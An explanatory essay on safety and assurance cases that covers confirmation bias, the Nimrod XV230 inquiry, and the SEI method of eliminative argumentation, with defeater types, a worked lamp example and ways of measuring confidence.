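# Defeaters and eliminative argumentation in assurance cases

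## Why safety arguments need challenging

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some critical property. When that property is safety, engineers usually call the document a safety case. UK regulators require one before they approve new defence, nuclear and rail systems, and the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of infusion pumps for one. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to three disasters, the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

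The older way of assuring a system is to follow a standard. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software, and developers produce evidence of having met them. The guidelines don't explicitly say why meeting the objectives is enough. A developer who writes an assurance case has to supply that reason. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, regards this explicit argument as the main novelty of the approach. It allows developers to justify new methods and new kinds of system, for which the record of past accidents offers little guidance. Someone also has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

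Usually the company that builds or operates the system writes the case, and a regulator or another assessor judges it. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine practitioners and safety experts, two of them assessors at a US federal certifying agency. One assessor described the case as a way for manufacturers to present their design to somebody who knows nothing about it and convince them that it is safe. Some of the nine saw a danger that a manufacturer could overlook or omit something because of bias or a conflict of interest. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this problem is.

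### Claims, argument and evidence

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, explains the parts of an assurance case using the example of a pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin. The top claim, which the whole case is meant to establish, is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Whoever writes the case must first define the terms in this claim. A design document identifies the pump, and the user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.

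The pump's hazard log, a running list of its known dangers, has three entries: the patient's blood sugar falls too low, it rises too high, or the pump causes an infection. Three smaller claims, one for each hazard, therefore support the top claim. The author keeps dividing these claims until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the smaller claims and the smaller claims to the top one.

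Rushby calls arguments like this one inductive, meaning that the premises give strong reason to accept the conclusion but don't guarantee it. Even if the pump's maker has tested its dose control, the measuring equipment may have been faulty, or the pump may overdose patients in untested conditions. The pump could also be dangerous even if all three smaller claims are true, because the hazard log might omit a fourth hazard. A defeater is a stated reason, like any of these, why a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step in the case might be wrong.

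Authors can write a case as prose, but many draw it as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, shows claims as "goals" linked down to the evidence and emphasizes the structure of the whole argument. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the firm Adelard, uses similar diagrams but puts more stress on the written justification for each step. Both draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument from the 1950s, in which rebuttals, the circumstances where a claim might not hold, are a basic element. GSN did not provide for drawing counter-arguments until the third version of the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network.

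### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support one's existing beliefs. It is mostly unconscious, so honest engineers are as prone to it as cynical ones.

The usual definition of a safety case encourages one-sided evidence gathering. The UK's Military Aviation Authority, for example, defines a safety case as a compelling argument that an air system is safe for a given use. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) criticises definitions of this kind because they give the author the conclusion in advance. The author then collects and analyses the evidence in favour, but pursues the evidence against less energetically or leaves it scattered. The UK's nuclear regulator instead defines a safety case as a description of a site's risks and the reasonably practicable measures against them, which leaves open whether the site is safe. The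 SCSC guidance adds that a well-built case that fails to establish its top claim is still a success, because it shows people that the system isn't ready.

Hawkins notes that if a team starts writing the safety case only when the system is complete, the pressure to show that the system is safe increases, and the work can no longer influence the design. SCSC gives the example of authors who have spent years on a finished case and may reject, without proper consideration, reports that the system is failing in service more often than their analysis predicted. Some engineers also suspect that the diagrams encourage bias, since an author who starts from "the system is safe" and works downwards is looking for support at every step. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested experimentally whether the choice of notation influences the argument.

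### The Nimrod review

The best-known example of a safety case that failed is that of the RAF's Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling from another aircraft, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. The danger came from design flaws that the manufacturers had introduced in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

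The aircraft had a safety case meant to find exactly this sort of hazard. It was prepared between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. In the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave says those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that they treated the safety case as paperwork.

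BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and gave its customer the impression that it had finished the task. It left Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, open and unclassified, and the ministry's project team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped to write the case, and very few people there knew that it existed. He judged that a safety case prepared with proper care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

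Engineers often and rightly cite Nimrod as a warning against assuming the conclusion. But the programme also had weak versions of two obvious remedies, a written record of doubts and an independent critic, and neither helped. H73, the hazard that most likely killed the crew, was already on the list of hazards. It stayed unanswered, and the project team could still close the safety case without showing that it was under control. QinetiQ was supposed to check the work but did not, and its role was to advise rather than to argue that the aircraft was dangerous. Besides bias, Haddon-Cave blamed poor management of the work and years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry.

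The review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to focus attention on managing risk instead of assuming safety. It also recommended that the armed services and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Haddon-Cave warned users of GSN and CAE against looking for evidence to support a conclusion already assumed. In December 2009, the ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases, according to Haddon-Cave's statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009). In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in its own processes and apologised. In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable", if people use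 them properly.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an expert consultant to the US presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill when many people were proposing safety cases as the answer. She read what she could find about them and argued against basing US regulation on them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011). She later summarised her arguments for a mailing list of safety engineers, in a thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014).

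Confirmation bias comes first in that summary. Leveson wrote that it had led to incorrect safety cases, including most of the published ones she had seen, and that it affects reviewers as much as authors. Unless someone finds a way to combat it, she expects safety cases to work less well than prescriptive rules drawn from past experience. She also argued that no regulator can be expert in every kind of argument a company might put forward. Staffing is another obstacle. Norway had about 100 people doing compliance and audit work for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had roughly 60 inspectors for 3,500. She pointed out that few objective studies had compared safety cases with the alternatives, and that civil aviation relies on prescriptive rules and has one of the best accident records.

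Leveson proposes countering the bias by having certifiers try to show that the system is unsafe. SCSC sympathises but worries that a purely negative exercise would replace one bias with another. It proposes a definition under which a single case sets out both the safe and unsafe characteristics of a system.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the UK's offshore safety case regime after Piper Alpha, thought that Leveson had relied too heavily on Nimrod and had no source for her claim that offshore oil saw much higher accident rates under safety cases. But in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* he largely agrees with her about bias, which he says is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the regulator. This is a sensible reply if regulators are better at seeing faults than the people who write safety cases, but Leveson doubts that they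 are. Neither cites an experiment that would settle the question. In the same mailing-list thread, Andrew Rae of the University of York suggested some that might help. Researchers could test whether an explicit safety argument makes a reviewer better or worse at finding weaknesses, and how far they can "prime" a reviewer to believe that a system is safe.

In *Safety Cases*, the York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who come from the community that developed GSN, concede a good deal to critics. They say the risk of confirmation bias is credible and deserves consideration. They also agree with Leveson that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, but add that the same is true of most safety activities, because effects on safety are hard to measure. They think the useful comparison is between a safety case regime and whatever would replace it. They reject some other objections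 as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers only ever produce a safety case at the end of development. However, Hawkins's later paper lists after-the-fact safety cases among the weaknesses of current practice, so this does sometimes happen.

Critics and defenders agree that someone should look for reasons why the system is unsafe, but they have not settled who should do it or where the results should go. One option is to make authors write defeaters into the case and deal with each one before the case is finished. Another is to appoint a devil's advocate, a person or team assigned to argue against a proposal, separately from those who argue for it. SCSC compares this to a court, where prosecution and defence present separate cases to the same jury, and says that it does not matter whether there are two cases or one, provided that the decision-maker considers both sides.

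The people who write a safety case know the system best, but they also have the most to gain from its approval. An outsider has less at stake but may know much less, or may not read the reports, as happened with QinetiQ. It therefore matters whether the safety argument should include the case against safety or a separate challenger should make it.

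## How an eliminative argument is built

To support a claim with eliminative argumentation, authors write the reasons to doubt it into the safety case and eliminate them one at a time. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and published it in stages in 2012, 2013 and 2015.

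*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) addresses how confident a reader should be that an assurance case is right, and what would increase that confidence. It argues that confidence grows as people identify reasons for doubt and remove them. The paper draws on Francis Bacon's method of supporting a conclusion by elimination, and on philosophers' work on defeasible reasoning, which is reasoning that gives good support for a conclusion but that new information can overturn.

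### Bacon's eliminative induction

Bacon set out his method in the *Novum Organum* of 1620. Graydon's NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016) summarises it for safety engineers. To understand heat, for example, a scientist compiles three tables. The first lists cases where heat is present, such as the sun's rays and lightning. The second lists similar cases where heat is absent, and the third lists cases where the amount of heat varies. The scientist then looks for a property that always occurs with heat, is always absent without it, and always increases and decreases with it.

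Bacon had a low opinion of induction that only collects positive instances. He held that a general rule gains support as it holds in more relevant circumstances, and that a single counterexample refutes it. He planned to define his method more precisely in a later volume but never did.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later worked out much of the missing detail. One of his examples is von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch tested whether bees would return to a transparent source of sugar on a piece of blue cardboard. Bees that came back might have been recognising its shape or smell, so he varied those too. Repeating the first test could expose a mistake in it, but he could rule out smell only by varying it.

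The SEI method follows this principle by basing confidence on which doubts the evidence has removed. A long run of successes that removes no new doubt adds no confidence. The method also adapts Cohen's way of grading support into a count of eliminated defeaters, called Baconian probability.

### Pollock and the three kinds of defeater

Bacon's method doesn't specify what sorts of doubt an engineer should look for in an argument, so the SEI authors turned to Toulmin's account of rebuttals and the philosopher John Pollock's theory of how new information defeats a conclusion. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock contrasts conclusive reasons, which logically guarantee their conclusions, with prima facie reasons, which only create a presumption in favour of them. Defeaters are considerations that overturn that presumption.

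Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but not a reason to think that the conclusion is false. For example, if an object looks red, we have a reason to think it is red. If we then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, we lose that reason, but we gain no reason to think the object is some other colour, since red things also look red in red light.

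Goodenough and colleagues illustrate the difference with an argument adapted from Toulmin: Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is a British citizen. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, the conclusion is false, so his renunciation is a rebutting defeater. If his parents were both foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, being born there would not be enough to make him a citizen, but he could still have become one later by living in the United Kingdom. His parents' status is an undercutting defeater, because the premise is true but the conclusion may or may not be. They took a third kind, the undermining defeater, from the computer scientist Henry Prakken. It is a reason to doubt the premise. If Harry was really born in London, for example, the argument fails even though he may well be British.

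In an assurance case, rebutting defeaters attack claims, undermining defeaters attack evidence, and undercutting defeaters attack the reasoning that connects them. Although a rebutting defeater would make the claim false, the SEI method doesn't treat it as more serious than the other two. Any remaining reason for doubt matters, so an author has to eliminate defeaters of all three kinds.

It is still useful to distinguish undermining from undercutting defeaters, because they call for different work. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) gives the example of a claim that software is reliable, based on evidence that static analysis, an automated inspection of the code without running it, found no coding errors. This evidence could be wrong. The tool may miss some errors, the engineers may have used it incorrectly or on only part of the code, or a person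 checking its warnings may have dismissed a real error. A better tool or a more careful check would remove these undermining defeaters. But the software could also have timing errors, an error-prone user interface or mistakes in its specification, none of which static analysis can detect. To remove these undercutting defeaters, the engineers need a different kind of evidence.

### The elements of the argument

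Under the 2012 report's method, an author writes an ordinary assurance case and then a separate "confidence case", which shows the defeaters for each step and how the evidence eliminates them. *Eliminative Induction*, a short paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein the next year, put claims, evidence and defeaters together in one diagram, the confidence map. The 2015 report named the whole approach "eliminative argumentation". *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) extracted the approach's rules from the published documentation to test a language model's grasp of them. The table lists the main elements.

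| Element | Meaning | Wording or mark |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that is either true or false | "The system is reliable" |
| Evidence | Data, with the interpretation that matters to the argument | A noun phrase followed by "showing", as in "test records showing no failures" |
| Inference rule | The general rule that justifies a step in the argument | "If P, then Q" |
| Rebutting defeater | A reason why a claim might be false | Begins with "Unless" |
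| Undermining defeater | A reason why a piece of evidence might be unreliable | Begins with "But" |
| Undercutting defeater | A reason why a conclusion might not follow even if its premises are true | Begins with "Unless" |
| "Assumed OK" terminator | The author considers the answer to a doubt obvious and takes the defeater to be false | A mark at the end of a branch |
| "Is OK" terminator | The inference rule is a tautology, true by definition, so it has no undercutting defeater | A mark on the rule |

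In most assurance cases, the inference rules are implicit. An arrow runs from a claim to the evidence beneath it, and the reader has to work out why the evidence is enough. An eliminative argument includes the rule as a separate element, so people can attach an undercutting defeater to it.

In a GSN diagram, a branch normally ends at a piece of evidence. In an eliminative argument, the author must also consider what could be wrong with the evidence, and the branch ends only at one of the two terminators. According to Graydon, authors use "assumed OK" when they judge that raising another doubt would be unproductive. A reviewer can dispute that judgement.

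"Is OK" is a stronger mark that authors can rarely use. The 2012 report gives an example from software testing. A basic block is a stretch of program instructions with one entrance and one exit, and Goodenough and colleagues define an "egregious" error as one that makes the program fail every time it reaches the error. If every block has run successfully at least once, no block contains an egregious error. Given that definition, the conclusion only restates the premise, so the rule cannot fail.

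### Why evidence supports a claim only indirectly

Under the rules that Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues list, an author can connect evidence to a defeater but not directly to a claim. Each inference rule has an eliminated defeater on exactly one side, so some rules lead from evidence to an eliminated defeater and others lead from eliminated defeaters to a claim.

Under Bacon's principle, a test that eliminates no defeater is irrelevant, however impressive it looks. Goodenough and colleagues call a successful test result meaningless by itself until someone identifies which reason for doubt it eliminates.

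Suppose the defeater is that the system fails more than once in 15,000 tests. Goodenough and colleagues say that once the system has passed 15,000 tests, another 15,000 successes add no confidence, because the first 15,000 have already removed the doubt. The extra tests are evidence of a lower failure rate, but an author who wants credit for them has to state a stricter claim, with a doubt that they can remove. This requirement is reasonable for safety cases, where it is easy to accumulate test reports without asking what they rule out.

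The original method also lets an author support a claim only by eliminating doubts about it, not with smaller claims as in the insulin pump case. Goodenough and Weinstock later relaxed this rule in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023), which they wrote with two engineers from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs. They allow smaller claims because they found breaking up a complex claim useful in practice.

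### The argument for a lamp

An electric light provides a simple example of an eliminative argument. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, consider a newly installed light that depends on a bulb, a switch and some wiring. Their method, Assurance 2.0, builds a positive argument and tests it with defeaters. The tree below instead applies the SEI rules to a similar light, with invented test results.

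The electrician starts with the claim that the light will turn on when somebody presses the switch, and asks what would make it false. The SEI authors recommend listing the defeaters before thinking about how to eliminate them, because the list determines what evidence the argument needs. This example has three rebutting defeaters, one for each part. The electrician then looks for evidence against each one, and asks what could be wrong with that evidence and with the rule that makes it relevant.

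- Claim: The light will turn on when somebody presses the switch.
  - Rebutting defeater 1: Unless the bulb is faulty.
    - Evidence: Test record showing that the bulb lit up in another lamp.
      - Undermining defeater: But the record is for a different bulb. *Assumed OK.*
    - Inference rule: If the bulb lit up in another lamp, it is not faulty.
      - Undercutting defeater: Unless the bulb has broken since the test. *Assumed OK.*
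  - Rebutting defeater 2: Unless the switch fails to close the circuit.
    - Evidence: Meter reading showing that the switch closes the circuit.
      - Undermining defeater: But the meter is inaccurate. *Assumed OK.*
    - Inference rule: If the switch closes the circuit, it does not fail to close it. *Is OK.*
  - Rebutting defeater 3: Unless the wiring does not carry power to the lamp.
    - Evidence: Meter reading showing mains voltage at the switch.
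      - Undermining defeater: But the meter is inaccurate. *Assumed OK.*
    - Inference rule: If there is mains voltage at the switch, the wiring carries power to the lamp.
      - Undercutting defeater: Unless the wire between the switch and the lamp is broken.
        - Evidence: Meter reading showing that this wire is unbroken.
          - Undermining defeater: But the electrician tested the wrong wire. *Assumed OK.*
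        - Inference rule: If this wire is unbroken, it is not broken. *Is OK.*
  - Inference rule: If the bulb, switch and wiring are all free of these faults, the light will turn on.
    - Undercutting defeater: Unless the light can fail for some other reason. *Assumed OK.*

The bulb branch ends by assuming that the electrician remembers which bulb went into the other lamp and handled it gently on the way back. The electrician sees no point in doubting either assumption further. In the switch branch, the evidence shows exactly what the defeater denies, so the inference rule is a tautology and the only remaining doubt is about the meter.

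The wiring branch is longer because the first piece of evidence isn't enough. Voltage at the switch shows that power gets that far, but more wire runs from the switch to the lamp, so the conclusion could still be false even though the meter reading is correct. The electrician takes another reading to eliminate this undercutting defeater, and that reading needs the same scrutiny as the first. The third rebutting defeater is eliminated only after the second reading passes that scrutiny.

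The final inference rule belongs to the argument as a whole. It connects the elimination of all three rebutting defeaters to the claim.

### When a defeater remains

Now suppose that the last stretch of wire runs behind fresh plaster and the electrician can't test it. The wiring branch changes.

- Rebutting defeater 3: Unless the wiring does not carry power to the lamp. *Not eliminated.*
  - Evidence: Meter reading showing mains voltage at the switch.
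    - Undermining defeater: But the meter is inaccurate. *Assumed OK.*
  - Inference rule: If there is mains voltage at the switch, the wiring carries power to the lamp.
    - Undercutting defeater: Unless the wire between the switch and the lamp is broken. *Not eliminated.*

The rest of the tree stays the same. The voltage reading is still sound, but the rule that made it relevant is now in doubt, so the electrician can't use the reading to eliminate the third rebutting defeater. That leaves a reason to doubt the top claim, although nobody has shown that the wire is broken and the light may well turn on. In an ordinary assurance case, the electrician might have written "the wiring is sound" with the voltage reading beneath it, and a hurried reader might not have noticed that the reading covers only part of the wiring.

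The 2013 SEI paper by Goodenough and colleagues gives an example of an incomplete argument about the keypad that medical staff use to enter settings on a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous, and the evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs with no observed user errors. The detailed argument comes down to six specific doubts, and the paper treats four as eliminated. The other two are that the people who tried the keypad were not typical users and that they did not use it in typical conditions. Both are undercutting defeaters, since the logs could be accurate and still give little idea of how well nurses would manage with the keypad during a night shift.

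An author's next step depends on whether the doubt is open or confirmed. If the electrician cuts through the plaster and finds a broken wire, there is evidence against the claim. The 2012 report considers a system that sometimes fails at low temperatures and says the only choices are to fix the system or change the claim, for example by telling users not to operate it below freezing. Goodenough later added that the author can challenge the evidence of failure, if the reported fault turns out not to be one, or accept the evidence and have less confidence in the claim.

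If the wire is merely untested, the author can look for more evidence or leave the doubt in the argument. Diemert and colleagues mark a doubt that is left in as "residual" when the author judges it acceptable without further argument. They prefer to speak of "resolving" defeaters because complete elimination is often impossible. In their example, evidence about the wind and the path of a Pacific storm supports a forecast of snow in Vancouver. Each piece of evidence has an unanswered undermining defeater, and both defeaters stay in the diagram as residual doubts. The original keypad diagram leaves such doubts open, whereas a residual mark also records the author's judgement that they are tolerable. That judgement could be wrong, and a careless author could use the mark to dismiss inconvenient questions.

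### Is the list of doubts complete?

Even when every listed defeater is false, the claim doesn't automatically follow. Call the claim C and its rebutting defeaters D₁, D₂ and D₃. Each defeater is enough to make the claim false:

D₁ → not C, D₂ → not C, D₃ → not C

A faulty bulb means no light, and so does a faulty switch or faulty wiring. Suppose that the electrician proves all three defeaters false. To conclude from this that the light will turn on would be a fallacy called denying the antecedent. It is like reasoning that anyone who is in Paris is in France, that Marie isn't in Paris, and that she therefore isn't in France. The electrician needs another premise, running in the opposite direction:

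not C → (D₁ or D₂ or D₃)

The argument is valid with the premise that if the light fails to turn on, the cause is the bulb, the switch or the wiring. Without this premise, the three tests have ruled out only three of an unknown number of possible causes. Bloomfield and colleagues warn of the same fallacy when an author turns a positive argument into a negative one, and say that the step is valid if the implication holds in both directions.

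The extra premise is that the list of defeaters is complete. This is usually a claim about the world, so logic alone can't establish it. Goodenough and colleagues accept that nobody will identify every defeater, just as no hazard analysis is likely to find every hazard. The system's environment may change, or people may use the system in ways its designers never imagined. An author can at best identify as many defeaters as is reasonable and practicable.

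In the SEI method, doubt about completeness is an undercutting defeater on the inference rule that leads to the claim. In the lamp tree, it is the last line, "Unless the light can fail for some other reason". In the keypad argument, it is that the authors may have missed some relevant design errors. In the software example, the rule is that if no basic block contains an egregious error, then the program contains none, and the defeater is that somebody may have missed a block.

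An author can try to eliminate this defeater like any other. Diemert and colleagues give the example of a list of a component's failure modes, the ways it can go wrong. To answer the doubt that the list is incomplete, the author might argue that experienced people drew it up using a systematic method. That is a real reason for confidence, but it depends on a new inference rule, that experienced people with a systematic method find all the failure modes. This rule has its own undercutting defeaters. For example, the component may be of a new type, or the experts may share a blind spot. Diemert and colleagues concede that some residual doubt will remain, and that listing doubts is not enough to prevent confirmation bias. The author now has to ask whether the list of doubts is complete, instead of whether the smaller claims fully support the top claim.

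An author cannot stop the regress by adding a final catch-all defeater, such as "Unless anything else is wrong with the light". This makes any list of defeaters complete by definition, which justifies marking the inference rule "is OK". But no test can eliminate the new defeater, so the doubt about completeness has only moved from the rule to the list.

Mathematical proof doesn't remove all doubt either. Goodenough and Weinstock (2015), in *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World*, imagine a physical triangle with sides of length 3 and 4 that meet at a right angle. Pythagoras' theorem proves that the third side is 5, but the proof is about an ideal triangle, and someone has to measure the real one. If the two sides are accurate to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree, each with 99% confidence, confidence that the third side is within 0.02 of 5 is only 66%. The argument has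 an undermining defeater (the proof contains a mistake) and several undercutting ones (for example, the triangle isn't flat). The same doubts arise when engineers use a proof about a model of some software as evidence about the software itself.

In practice, the regress ends when the author decides to stop and either writes "assumed OK" or leaves the doubt open. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that most people find this disturbing at first. They reply that every safety case may be revised when new information arrives, and that engineers always have to decide at some point that they have considered enough doubts. The method only makes that decision explicit so that others can review it.

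This is a modest defence, and I think it is right as far as it goes.

An ordinary safety case has the same gap, but its diagram usually doesn't show it. Even when a doubt is visible, people may leave it unresolved, as happened with the Nimrod's open fire hazard. A line such as "Unless the light can fail for some other reason" fits every argument about a light, so a reviewer learns little from seeing it marked "assumed OK".

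The line becomes useful when somebody replaces it with a specific reason. Bloomfield and colleagues do this in their example of a light. They first argue that the light is OK because the bulb, switch and wiring are OK, and then add the doubt that these three cases are insufficient. They find that a part could work now and fail soon afterwards, so they conclude that the argument must also cover future failure and that "OK" should mean working for a specified time under a specified pattern of use. The revised claim needs new evidence, such as that the bulb is an LED or that its label gives a life of 10,000 hours. The electrician's tests could not have revealed the problem, because a light about to fail would pass all of them.

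## How much confidence eliminating doubts gives

Goodenough defines confidence in a claim as "absence of doubt", so confidence should rise as an author eliminates defeaters. The definition leaves open how far it rises and how a reader should compare an argument that answers a short list of doubts with one that answers most of a long list.

### Baconian probability

Cohen graded a hypothesis by how many kinds of relevant circumstance it had survived, such as changes of shape and smell in the bee experiments. The grades are ranks, like places in a race, so they show which hypothesis has more support but not how much more. The lowest grade means the hypothesis has no support yet, not that it is false.

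Goodenough and colleagues turned these grades into a count. If people have identified n reasons to doubt a claim and eliminated i of them, the claim has a Baconian probability of i|n, read "i out of n". This is not a fraction, so 3|5 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the claim is true. A score of 0|5 means that nobody has eliminated any of the doubts, whereas an ordinary probability of zero means that the claim is never true. A score of 5|5 means total confidence, but only with respect to the identified doubts.

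Only the most specific defeaters count toward the score, not the general doubts that authors break down into them. The keypad argument eliminates four of its six most specific defeaters, so it scores 4|6.

Suppose two electricians examine the same light. One lists a faulty bulb and a faulty switch, rules out both, and scores 2|2. The other lists ten possible faults, rules out nine, and scores 9|10. By the SEI definition, the first electrician has total confidence and the second doesn't. If the second electrician's remaining doubt is that the power might fail just as somebody presses the switch, the 9|10 argument is clearly better. If the remaining doubt is that nobody has connected the light to the mains, neither argument justifies the claim, but the first still scores 2|2 because that electrician never thought of the problem.

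Thinking of a new doubt can also make a case look worse. If the first electrician remembers the wire behind the plaster, the score drops from 2|2 to 2|3, although the light hasn't changed and the argument now considers one more possible problem. An author who wants a good score therefore has a reason to stop looking for doubts, or to pad the list. Adding ninety doubts that are easy to dismiss would turn 9|10 into 99|100 with the same doubt still open. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard record for each defeater, warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and asks authors to state how serious each one is and why they included or dismissed it.

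In a 2016 report on Baconian probability, Graydon objects that Cohen's grades were only rankings, so nobody should do arithmetic with them. Goodenough and colleagues say that the second number is "not so interesting". They care mainly about which doubts remain, because a reader can then decide whether those doubts deserve more work. This answers the problem of the two electricians well, but the count then adds little, because a reader who has the list of open doubts can judge them directly.

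### Credit for a resolved defeater

The SEI method assumes that eliminating a doubt adds confidence, but not everyone who uses defeaters agrees. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes two views. On the deductive view, resolving a defeater only returns the argument to where it was before anyone raised the doubt. On the defeasible view, which the SEI authors hold, finding and resolving the doubt adds confidence, although they never defined how much.

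In *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Diemert (2026) describes a claim with no support and one slightly credible defeater, which makes the claim look more likely false than true. On the deductive view, resolving the defeater only returns the claim to complete uncertainty, because the claim still has no support. On the defeasible view (which Diemert now calls "eliminative"), an author could in principle reach maximum belief in a claim by resolving defeaters alone, so Diemert advises authors to check that such claims also have adequate positive support. He also describes a strict view, on which any unresolved defeater defeats the claim completely, and which might suit systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

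Diemert built the deductive view into Hobbs and Lloyd's method, which represents an argument as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. In one example, two supporting claims that are certainly true give their parent claim a probability of 0.80. If a defeater with a weight of 0.7 is also certainly true, it multiplies this probability by 0.3, which leaves 0.24. Resolving the defeater restores the probability to 0.80 but can't raise it above that.

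A short calculation shows the assumptions behind each view. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the light works, a 20% chance that the bulb is faulty, a 5% chance that the wire is broken and a 15% chance of some other fault, with at most one fault present. If a perfect test rules out a faulty bulb, the remaining possibilities add up to 80%, so the chance that the light works rises to 60/80, or 75%. Ruling out a broken wire as well raises it to 60/75, or 80%. Both eliminations increase confidence, as the defeasible view predicts.

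But an electrician who has tested the bulb and never thought about the wire takes it for granted that the wire is sound, and so puts the chance that the light works at 80%. On noticing that the wire could be broken, the electrician lowers the figure to 75%, and a successful test brings it back to 80%. This is the deductive view of the same light, with the same probabilities. In the defeasible view, the original confidence already allowed for the doubt, whereas in the deductive view it didn't. An author who discovers a doubt halfway through writing a case is often in this electrician's position, and shouldn't claim extra confidence for eliminating a doubt that they had overlooked.

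The calculation also shows that eliminating a likely fault adds more confidence than eliminating an unlikely one. Ruling out the bulb added 15 percentage points because a faulty bulb was quite likely. Ruling out a fault with a one in 10,000 chance would have added less than a hundredth of a point. The gain also depends on how reliable the test is. If it misses one faulty bulb in ten, the chance that the light works rises to only about 73%. However many named faults the electrician eliminates, the 15% chance of some other fault remains and makes up a growing share of the doubt that is left.

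All this applies to rebutting defeaters, which are rival accounts of the facts. But an undermining defeater, such as an inaccurate meter, only weakens a piece of evidence. Showing that the meter is accurate restores the reading to its full strength, which is much closer to the deductive view.

Philosophers have debated how closely elimination and Bayesian probability are related. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, cite James Hawthorne and Susan Vineberg on the link, and describe Bayesian methods as a way to choose among theories not yet refuted. Hawthorne goes further, arguing that Bayesian induction is itself a form of elimination, in which evidence pushes the probability of false rivals towards zero. The example of the light fits that description, but only because it starts with a probability for every rival, including the unnamed ones. The SEI count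 works without these probabilities, so it can't distinguish a likely fault from a far-fetched one.

### Weighing evidence in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby use probability to judge whether a piece of evidence is strong enough and to estimate confidence in the whole case. To judge evidence, they recommend confirmation measures, which compare how well the evidence fits the claim with how well it fits the alternatives. A high probability that a claim is true, given the evidence, may only show that the assessor believed it beforehand.

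One such measure comes from the codebreaking work of I. J. Good and Alan Turing during the Second World War. If C is the claim and E is the evidence, it is

log [ P(E given C) / P(E given not-C) ]

Suppose a safe system has a 0.9 chance of passing a test and an unsafe one has a 0.3 chance. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.10. If a safe system passes an easier test with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.90, the ratio is about 1.06 and the logarithm is about 0.05. A safe system is more likely to pass the easier test, but a pass is only weak evidence that the system is safe. An assessor who began with a 50% belief that the system was safe would move to 75% after a pass on the harder test and to about 51% after a pass on the easier one. It would take about 20 independent passes of the easier test to match one pass of the harder one.

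Evidence that looks favourable can count against a claim. Good imagined that we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world. If we pick a black raven, we are therefore probably in the second world, where the claim "all ravens are black" is false.

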